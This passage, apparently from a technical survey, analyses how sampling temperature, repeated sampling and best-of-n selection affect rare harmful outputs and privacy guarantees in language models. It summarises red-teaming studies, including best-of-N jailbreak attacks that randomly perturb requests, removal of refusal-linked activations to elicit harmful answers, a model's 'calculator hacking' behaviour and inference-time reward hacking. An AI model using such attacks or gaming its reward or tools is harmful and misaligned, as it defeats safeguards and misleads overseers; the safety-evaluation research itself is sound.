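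Quantization to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe model, where the rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. At temperature 1, the most vulnerable models' decisions varied across samples for up to 53.0 percent of prompts, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. The combined effect of quantization and temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

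The average can hide this much change because shifts in opposite directions cancel out, as they did for leak rates in the unlearning tests. Temperature could therefore seem to hardly matter in a study that reports only average harm.

Other studies do find weak effects, at least for some models or tasks:

- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures 0 and 0.7. Average harmfulness was always higher at 0.7 for models based on Llama, but there was no discernible effect for models based on Mistral.
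- *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) repeated content moderation decisions 1,000 times per case at each of four temperatures. In the 50 cases chosen for being unstable, the rate of changed decisions rose only from 62 percent at temperature 0.1 to 78 percent at temperature 1. The paper attributes most of the variation to ambiguity in the moderation rules.
- *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) used GPT 5.4 to look for flaws in software requirements, a task unrelated to safety. Its median precision stayed between 0.32 and 0.34 at every temperature from 0 to 1.

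None of these results covers temperatures above 1, so they are weak evidence about sampling at higher temperatures. They also can't show that temperature has no effect on rare failures. In the four-token example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes the forbidden answer more than 800 times less likely, but a test with ten responses at each temperature would almost certainly find no failures at either.

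### When higher temperature strengthens a guarantee

Flattening the distribution helps if the guarantee is about privacy. Suppose a model paraphrases a private document to hide who wrote it. Local differential privacy requires that replacing the document with any other changes the probability of each possible output by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means the output reveals less about the document.

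Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, point out that temperature sampling can provide this guarantee. It is a case of the exponential mechanism, a standard privacy method that picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon q/(2\Delta)}$. Here $q$ is the option's score, and $\Delta$ is the most that a change in the private input can change any score. If the logits are the scores, this is exactly the softmax at temperature $T = 2\Delta/\varepsilon$. Sampling one token therefore gives

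$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\Delta}{T}$$

The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which a new document lowers one token's logit by $\Delta$ and raises all the others by $\Delta$.

Raw logits have no fixed limits, so $\Delta$ could be infinite, as *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) notes. The software has to clip them, which means replacing any logit outside a range from $b_1$ to $b_2$ with the nearest end of the range. Each further token multiplies the possible change in probability again. For $n$ tokens, Utpala, Hooker and Chen (2023), in *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting*, prove a bound of

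$$\varepsilon = \frac{2n(b_2 - b_1)}{T}$$

For a paraphrase of 100 tokens with logits clipped to a range of width 10, $\varepsilon$ is 2,000 at temperature 1 and 1,000 at temperature 2. Even at temperature 2, the guarantee allows an output's probability to differ between two inputs by a factor of $e^{1000}$, which offers no meaningful protection. Reaching $\varepsilon = 10$ would take a temperature of 200. The token with the highest logit would then be only 5 percent more likely than the one with the lowest, and the paraphrase would be random words.

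Mattern and colleagues restrict the logits to between 0 and 1, which makes $\Delta$ at most 1. At temperature 20, a token could then be at most about 5 percent more likely than any other. Yet they report that their paraphrases at this temperature had a perplexity of 37, making them more predictable than the original film reviews. Their experiments therefore probably did not sample the way the guarantee requires.

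### Privacy in practice

Because the formal bounds are so loose, Utpala and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could identify the author. They paraphrased film reviews by ten people and trained a classifier to identify the author from the paraphrases. With Flan-T5 (3B) and unclipped logits, raising the temperature from 0.75 to 1.75 reduced the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.38 to 0.11, which is close to guessing. But the score for telling positive reviews from negative ones also fell close to guessing, from 0.73 to 0.52, so the high temperature hid the author mainly by destroying the review's content. At temperature 1.5, GPT-3.5's paraphrases made authors harder to identify while preserving the sentiment.

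Top-k sampling removes the formal guarantee. A token may be among the top $k$ for one document but not for another, so its probability can go from positive to exactly zero, and no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds that change. Truncation can make a forbidden answer impossible, but here the zeros also reveal information about the document. In the Flan-T5 test at temperature 1.75, top-k with $k = 40$ restored the sentiment score to 0.67 but also raised the author score to 0.29.

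Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, get a much better bound by blending $B$ private documents into one synthetic text. For each token, they run the model once with each document and once with none. They clip only the difference that each document makes to the logits, to at most $C$ in either direction, and average the results. One document can then change a logit by no more than $C/B$. For a text of up to $n$ tokens, the privacy bound is

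$$\rho = \frac{nC^2}{2B^2T^2}$$

where $\rho$ is a related measure of privacy loss that is convertible to $\varepsilon$. With 500 tokens, 31 documents and $C = 1$, $\rho$ is 0.26 at temperature 1. The standard conversion turns this into an $\varepsilon$ of about 4, if we accept a small allowance of one in a million for larger losses. At temperature 2, $\rho$ falls to 0.065 and $\varepsilon$ to about 2.

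This method can also truncate safely, because the tokens it keeps depend only on the logits computed without any private document. It keeps tokens with logits up to $2C/B$ below the usual top-$k$ cutoff, so tokens that the private documents would have lifted into the top $k$ can still appear.

These privacy guarantees limit how much the output can depend on the documents supplied when the model generates it. They do not cover text the model memorized in training, and Utpala and colleagues' proof explicitly assumes the model never trained on the private documents. They also do not limit harmful content, since a model that gives the same dangerous answer whatever document it receives has perfect differential privacy.

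## How rare outputs become near-certain across many samples

In the four-token example at temperature 1, the forbidden answer D appears once in a thousand responses on average. A user will almost certainly not see D in a single response, but will probably see it at least once in a thousand responses with the same weights, prompt and sampler.

### The repetition formula

If each response to a prompt fails independently with probability $p$, all $n$ responses avoid failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

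$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table gives the chance that D appears at least once. At temperature 1, the chance across 1,000 responses is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent. At temperature 2, it reaches 90 percent with 100 responses.

| Temperature | One response | 100 responses | 1,000 responses | 1,000,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00012% | 0.012% | 0.12% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
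| 1.5 | 0.8% | 57% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 90% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

When the failure probability $p$ is small, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ samples depends almost entirely on $np$, the expected number of failures, because $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-np}$. That chance is about 63 percent when $np$ is 1 and 95 percent when $np$ is 3. Halving $p$ means a persistent user needs only about twice as many samples to have the same chance of seeing a failure.

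An output with a probability of exactly zero, such as D under greedy decoding or top-k sampling with $k = 3$, will never appear, however many samples are drawn. Leak@k, the measure from research on unlearning, applies the same reasoning about repeated sampling to responses that leak a secret.

### When responses are not independent

Plain sampling gives independent responses if each one starts from the same prompt and uses fresh random numbers. If the software reuses a fixed seed, it may return the same response every time, in which case a thousand requests provide no more information than one.

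Retrying within a conversation also breaks the assumption, because the earlier answers become part of the prompt and can change the failure probability of the next attempt. An earlier refusal might make another refusal more likely, while a partly compliant answer might make full compliance more likely.

Agents use tools as well as writing text, so one attempt can also change the conditions for later ones. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, test agents on office tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. They reset the databases before every attempt, because changes left over from one attempt could make the next easier or harder.

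Even if the responses are not independent, the chance of at least one failure is between $p$ and $np$. For 100 responses at temperature 1, the chance of seeing D is therefore between 0.1 and 10 percent. Independent responses give a 9.5 percent chance, which is close to the worst case.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of repeated sampling on five open-weight models with safety training. They gave each model 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks. Each model answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1, for a total of more than 15 million sampled responses. A small judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

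| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response, not the chance that any one response is harmful. A request with only a one in 10,000 chance of failure per response has a 63 percent chance of being counted there. The two columns differ in sampler as well as number of responses, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. However, Angell and colleagues found that the share of requests with a harmful response rose steadily as they drew more samples at temperature 1.

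The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated samples. If it wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, 63 percent of the requests that a model always refused would appear to have a harmful response. But it flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for Olmo 3, which would imply an error rate of at most about one in 50,000 if errors were equally likely on every request. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 74.0 percent for Llama 3.1, unless the judge is much worse at recognising that model's refusals.

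The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 tied under greedy decoding. With fewer samples, Llama gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples per request the order reversed. This can happen if Llama has more requests with a very small probability of a harmful response, while Qwen has more with a moderate probability.

### Estimating small probabilities with an unsafe model

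Drawing 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, and it still gives a poor estimate when only one or two of them are harmful. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered, unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. If $P(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the original model and $U(y)$ is its probability under the unsafe version, the estimate from $k$ responses is

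$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P(y_i)}{U(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an unsafe version of the four-token model produces D half the time. Each D then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each refusal counts as zero, so the average comes to 0.001. With 100 draws, the typical error is about 10 percent of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 draws to be as accurate.

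Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by partly removing a pattern in the network's internal activity that is associated with refusing. If they change the model too much, it produces harmful answers that the original would hardly ever give, and the correction factors become erratic. To bring the unsafe version closer to the original, they either mix the two models' next-token probabilities or use the unsafe version only for the first few tokens. They tune these settings on a tenth of the requests.

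The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. For example, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. It requires access to the weights, and it can badly underestimate the risk if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original gives.

Because the new estimates took less compute, it was practical to test how much wording matters. Another model, Grok 3, reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the rewordings were not meant to be jailbreaks. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1's estimated failure probability was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28 percent with the riskiest rewording. Ten responses to that rewording would have a 96 percent chance of including a harmful one. This compares the original with the worst of 25 alternatives, and estimates near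 one in 8 million are very rough, but in the study, rewording shifted estimates by several orders of magnitude across the benchmark.

### Why the average failure rate is not enough

When prompts differ this much, their average failure rate does not determine what share of them will fail at least once over repeated tries. The table shows how that share grows with the number of tries per prompt for three sets of prompts, each with an average failure probability of 0.001.

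| Set of prompts | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails with probability 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10% fail with probability 0.01, the rest never | 0.1% | 0.96% | 6.3% | 10% |
| 1% fail with probability 0.1, the rest never | 0.1% | 0.65% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

A test with one response per prompt can't distinguish these sets. After 1,000 tries per prompt, 63 percent of the prompts in the first set have failed at least once, compared with 1 percent in the third. For a given average failure rate and number of tries, this share is highest when every prompt is equally risky, so putting the average into the repetition formula gives an upper limit on that share.

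The sets also call for different remedies. In the third set, a developer could find the risky prompts by sampling each one a few dozen times, then train the model to refuse them. In the first set, no prompt is much riskier than the others, so the developer would have to reduce a small probability on every prompt.

### How uneven risk produces a power law

Real sets of prompts usually contain a wide range of failure probabilities. In 2024, John Hughes and colleagues studied an attack that makes random changes to a harmful request, such as altering its capital letters, and tries again until it gets a harmful answer. For most models, the share of requests that had not yet succeeded fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. (Strictly, they measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is nearly the same number once most requests have succeeded.)

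This was puzzling because the repetition formula predicts a much faster, exponential fall for any single request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that both patterns hold. Each request follows an exponential curve, but the easy ones succeed early, so the remaining requests have smaller and smaller probabilities of success per attempt. After $N$ attempts, most of those remaining have a probability below roughly $1/N$. The overall curve therefore depends on how many requests have probabilities close to zero.

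Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. "Best-of-N" here means that an attacker makes $N$ attempts and needs one success, not that a system returns the highest-scoring of several responses. They assume that the probabilities across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of requests that have succeeded at least once after $N$ attempts is then

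$$1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers. The approximation holds for large $N$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the speed: ten times as many attempts leave 10 percent of the unbroken requests still unbroken if $\alpha = 1$, but 40 percent if $\alpha = 0.4$.

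A set of prompts whose failure probabilities follow a beta distribution with $\alpha = 0.4$ and the same average of 0.001 falls between the sets in the table. About 39 percent of these prompts fail at least once in 1,000 tries, and 73 percent in 10,000.

Feng and colleagues' formula implies that risk grows slowly when $\alpha$ is small, although they write at one point that it grows rapidly. Once the approximation holds, reducing the unbroken share from 20 to 5 percent takes 4 times as many attempts if $\alpha = 1$ and 32 times as many if $\alpha = 0.4$.

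The test used 159 harmful requests, three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges. Results from 100 attempts per request were used to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. The average error across the 12 combinations was 1.7 percentage points, and the largest was 6.1. A simpler method, which applies the repetition formula to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.0 points on average. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts can never succeed, but as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, a count of zero does not mean that the true probability is zero.

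The ranking of attacks changed with the number of attempts, as the ranking of models did in the study by Angell and colleagues. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than prompts from a model trained to write attacks, but more often by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, according to one of the judges, the random changes had succeeded on 93 percent of the requests and the trained model's prompts on 75 percent.

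The beta distribution implies that every request eventually succeeds. If greedy decoding, truncation or a filter makes success impossible for some requests, the curve levels off below 100 percent. Feng and colleagues give a version of the formula with a fixed share of unbreakable requests, but with 100 attempts it is hardly possible to tell a success probability of zero from one in a million. Their main tests also extend the curve only tenfold. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a different exception, in which success rose faster than a power law. Hughes's attack broke every request for one Llama model within the available attempts, so no very hard requests were left to slow the curve.

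### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Instead of repeating the same prompts, a developer may want to know what will happen with more prompts than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how risky the riskiest of, say, 100,000 prompts will be from a test of 1,000. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability $p$ of each test prompt and convert it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
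2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

On this scale, a straight line means that $-\ln p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a failure probability of 0.0001, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.001. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.18 and 3.89, so the forecast failure probability is about 0.006 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 0.02 for the riskiest in 100,000.

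The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a large sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is a straight line on this scale.

The tests of the method used requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written prompts per topic. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. To save computation, the tests usually measured the probability that a model would output one specific sentence containing the dangerous information.

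Forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both of those figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line fit.

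The probability of one sentence doesn't include the probability of other sentences that give the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, although they excluded topics where the first 100 prompts included one that failed at least half the time. Angell and colleagues' sampling method could reduce the computation needed for such direct estimates.

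The forecasts assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. Attackers who adapt to the model break this assumption. Even without adaptation, a test can miss a rare kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a kind that appears once in a hundred million prompts. A test of one million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion later prompts would contain about a hundred.

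Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was lower than the true maximum for all eleven models. They show mathematically that random variation usually raises a forecast based on the ten highest scores, so the consistent underestimates suggest that the tail isn't straight or that rare kinds of prompt were missing from the test. They propose training the model until its tail fits the line. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60.

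### Many users instead of one

A model that serves many users receives many different prompts, usually with one response to each. If prompt $i$ has failure probability $p_i$, Jones and colleagues define the aggregate risk as the chance of at least one failure:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of $n$ users sends one prompt drawn independently at random from the same population, the probability of at least one failure is $1-(1-\bar{p})^n$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average failure probability. For 1,000 users, this is 63 percent for all three sets of prompts in the earlier table. The average is therefore the right number to use here, although it was misleading for one persistent user, as long as it is taken over prompts that match what users actually send. A benchmark of harmful requests does not meet this condition, because most real prompts are harmless.

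If greedy decoding is fully deterministic, each prompt fails either always or never. Repeating a prompt then adds no risk, but each new user might send a prompt that fails. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use greedy decoding to measure the risk from new prompts, for failures such as extremely long responses. They generate random prompts, keep those with the worst results, search for similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst tenth, the last group represents the worst one in a thousand prompts. The estimates apply only to their artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

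*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method from OpenAI. It takes real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removes that model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. A grading model then counts the failures. Across three releases of GPT-5 models and 20 kinds of failure, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but they were closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half.

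The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. With 100,000 independent responses, the chance of at least one case is 82 percent at the lower rate and nearly 100 percent at the higher one. At this scale, the expected number of failures is more informative than the chance of at least one, which differs by only about 18 percentage points despite the 21-fold error in the rate.

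Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the real one, including in how the two sample responses and use tools. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. Angell and colleagues describe a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response, and approximate the chance of at least one harmful response as $np = 1$. But $np$ is the expected number of harmful responses per day, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

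### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Research on capabilities uses the same arithmetic with successes in place of failures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all $k$ succeed. An attacker looking for one harmful answer benefits from a high pass@k. A guarantee that no failure occurs in $n$ responses is a claim about pass^n, where a safe response counts as a success.

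Li and colleagues measured success over 20 attempts at each of 507 office tasks. Qwen3.8 (27B) succeeded on 51.7 percent of single attempts. It succeeded at least once on 89.4 percent of the tasks but all 20 times on only 10.9 percent.

Uneven risk also affects these figures. If every task had a 51.7 percent chance of success, the model would almost certainly succeed at least once on all of them, and its chance of succeeding 20 times in a row on any one task would be about two in a million. The real results are less extreme because the model nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others.

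Claude Opus 5 had a higher single-attempt success rate than Qwen3.8, at 66.5 percent. It succeeded all 20 times on 47.5 percent of the tasks, which made it more than four times as likely as Qwen3.8 to complete a task every time. A single-attempt average would not have revealed this difference. Kimi K3 fell between the two on single attempts, at 57.4 percent, but succeeded all 20 times on only 17.6 percent of the tasks.

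## What selecting the best of several responses changes

Repeated sampling gives the user many responses, while best-of-n draws just as many but shows only the one with the highest score. The scoring rule therefore determines whether the extra draws make a forbidden answer more or less likely. In the four-token example, sixteen draws can make the forbidden answer about sixteen times as likely as in a single response, or practically eliminate it.

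### A bound that holds for any scoring rule

Suppose each response from the inner sampler fails with probability $p$. Best-of-n returns one of its $n$ draws, so it can return a failure only if at least one draw is a failure. If all $n$ are failures, no rule can avoid returning one. For independent draws, the failure probability $q_n$ of the returned response therefore satisfies

$$p^n \le q_n \le 1-(1-p)^n \le np$$

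The last step adds up each draw's chance of failure, so, as with repeated sampling, it doesn't require the draws to be independent. The lower limit does require independence, because if a fixed seed makes all the draws identical, even a perfect selection rule leaves the failure probability at $p$.

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 16$, a rule that ranks failures above everything else reaches the upper limit, about 1.6 percent. A perfect safety filter reaches the lower limit of $10^{-48}$. A rule that picks at random leaves the probability at 0.1 percent. If $p$ is exactly zero, so is $q_n$, because selection can only return responses that the inner sampler generated.

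Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each response when no two responses have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than response $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The highest of $n$ scores is at or below a given level only if all $n$ scores are, so

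$$P_n(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The table shows the probability of the forbidden answer D, calculated with this formula, under four scoring rules. All four rules rank refusal C above B and B above A.

| Where the rule ranks D | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above every refusal | 0.1% | 0.40% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40% |
| Above A and B, below C | 0.1% | 0.38% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.002% |
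| Above A, below B and C | 0.1% | 0.29% | 0.33% | 0.009% | practically 0 |
| Below every refusal | 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A rule can make D more likely without ranking it first. If a rare failure outscores a share $u$ of all responses, best-of-n makes it about $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely. For $n = 16$, this increases the risk when $u$ is above 83 percent. The middle rows also show that the risk can rise and then fall as $n$ grows, so a test at $n = 4$ doesn't establish the risk at $n = 64$.

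The bound assumes that the software selects among complete responses. Some systems instead choose the best of $n$ continuations after every block of tokens. Each choice can make a continuation up to $n$ times as likely, so with $n = 16$, two blocks can make a response up to 256 times as likely.

An operator with a safety filter can also redraw until a response passes, a method Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. With a perfect filter, this removes all failures and takes 1.001 draws on average in the four-token example. If the filter passes every refusal but misses a tenth of the failures, the failure probability is about 0.01 percent, and further draws can't reduce it.

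### The usual distance formula

Researchers often describe how much best-of-n changes a model by giving its KL divergence from the inner sampler. This is the average of $\log(P_n(y)/P(y))$ over the responses that best-of-n returns, where $P(y)$ is the probability of $y$ in a single draw. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The usual formula is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives about 1.84 nats for $n = 16$.

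To derive the formula, we assume that every response has a tiny probability and a different score, and replace each score with its percentile $u$, the share of responses that score lower. A single draw's percentile is uniform between 0 and 1, and the highest of $n$ percentiles has density $nu^{n-1}$. The distance is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ under the same density is $-1/n$, which gives the formula.

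Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, so the true distance never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at $n = 16$ and 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$, and it keeps growing with $n$. The formula overestimates the distance here because the draws contain duplicates, and once the better output is among them, more draws don't change the result.

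The size of the error depends on how often draws repeat. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For $n = 16$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this bound is less than 0.0005 nats, so the formula is accurate for most long responses. It is poor for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was clearly too high once $n$ reached about 20.

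*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same upper bound under weaker assumptions, which allow different responses to have the same score. The formula is exact if there are infinitely many possible responses and their scores vary continuously.

### What a small distance says about rare failures

The distance is an average, so a rare failure contributes very little to it. In the four-token example with $n = 16$, the true distance is 1.46 nats and the failure probability is 1.6 percent if the rule ranks D above every refusal, compared with 1.45 nats and $10^{-48}$ if it ranks D below them. Nearly all of the distance comes from replacing refusal A with refusals B and C, which has no effect on safety.

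A small distance between two samplers limits how much common behaviour can change. If they are 0.02 nats apart, the probability of any event differs between them by at most 10 percentage points. But a failure probability of 0.1 percent could rise to about 1.2 percent, a twelvefold increase.

Mroueh also bounds other measures of distance for best-of-n. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability of any event, and the chi-squared divergence gives extra weight to responses whose probability rises a lot. The table shows how high the failure probability could rise from 0.1 percent under each bound alone.

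| Bound for n = 16 | Value | Highest failure probability it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.78 | 78% |
| KL divergence | 1.84 nats | 36% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 7.26 | 8.6% |
| The n-fold bound | 16 times | 1.6% |

Beirami and colleagues suggest that a bound on the KL divergence could help compliance teams ensure that a deployed system stays close to a safe model. For rare failures, the n-fold bound would be much more useful to those teams, and it requires only $n$ and the inner sampler's failure probability.

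### Over-optimizing an imperfect score

In practice, the scoring rule is usually a reward model, which makes mistakes. As $n$ grows, the top-scoring response is increasingly likely to be one whose score is too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Most experiments on this problem use questions with known answers, because researchers can check the responses automatically.

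In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a small reward model to select among answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tested a remedy they call caution. It trains another network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers and uses the prediction error as a penalty, so unusual answers lose points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

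| Test | Reward model, at its best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best on two of the three tests. The penalty helped on all three, even though the extra network had trained only on school maths. The penalty would work for safety only if that network rates harmful responses as unusual.

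A better reward model can prevent the decline. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used four reward models to pick the best of 8,192 answers from Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini to each GSM8K problem. Compared with single answers, accuracy fell 5.6 percent with the smallest reward model and rose 4.1, 12.1 and 13.1 percent with the three larger ones.

They also prove that best-of-n can get worse once $n$ passes a threshold. The n-fold bound helps explain why. If a reward model's typical error on single draws is $\varepsilon$, its average squared error on the selected response can be up to $n$ times $\varepsilon^2$, so the typical error can grow to $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.05 could become 0.2 at $n = 16$ and 1 at $n = 400$, where the score may be worthless.

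### Why the highest scores matter most

A reward model can be right on average and still select wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of each group follow a bell curve. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy first rises with $n$ and then falls towards zero. If the means are $d$ apart and the standard deviations are $s$ apart, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

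$$n^* = e^{(d/s)^2/2}$$

With $d = 1.5$ and $s = 0.5$, $n^*$ is about 90. About 71 percent of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined had this combination of a higher mean for correct answers and a wider spread for wrong ones.

Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some problems falls. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, raising the number of responses $n$ from 32 to 8,192 increased overall accuracy from 33.5 to 39.5 percent. On the problems where over-optimization occurred, accuracy fell from 15.7 to 4.9 percent. Some decline was inevitable because Yano and colleagues selected these problems for showing one, but the size of the drop shows how badly selection can do on particular problems.

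The n-fold bound limits this kind of damage when failures are rare. If one draw in a thousand is harmful, best-of-16 returns a harmful response at most 1.6 percent of the time, however bad the reward model is. Wrong answers were common in these experiments, so the bound offered little protection.

### Remedies for over-optimization

The simplest remedy is to choose a smaller $n$. Yano and colleagues estimate $n^*$ during sampling and stop when they reach it. They do this by fitting two bell curves to the scores, without knowing which answers are correct. On the over-optimized problems, this raised accuracy at a budget of 8,192 responses from 4.9 to 8.6 percent. Across all problems, it used 28 percent less computation and barely changed accuracy.

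Khalaf and colleagues instead use a sample of responses with known true quality to choose $n$. They also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the responses at random but is more likely to pick those with high scores. In one test, the reward model was wrong only about the top 5 percent of responses. From about $n = 50$, the softer version achieved roughly 10 percent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n.

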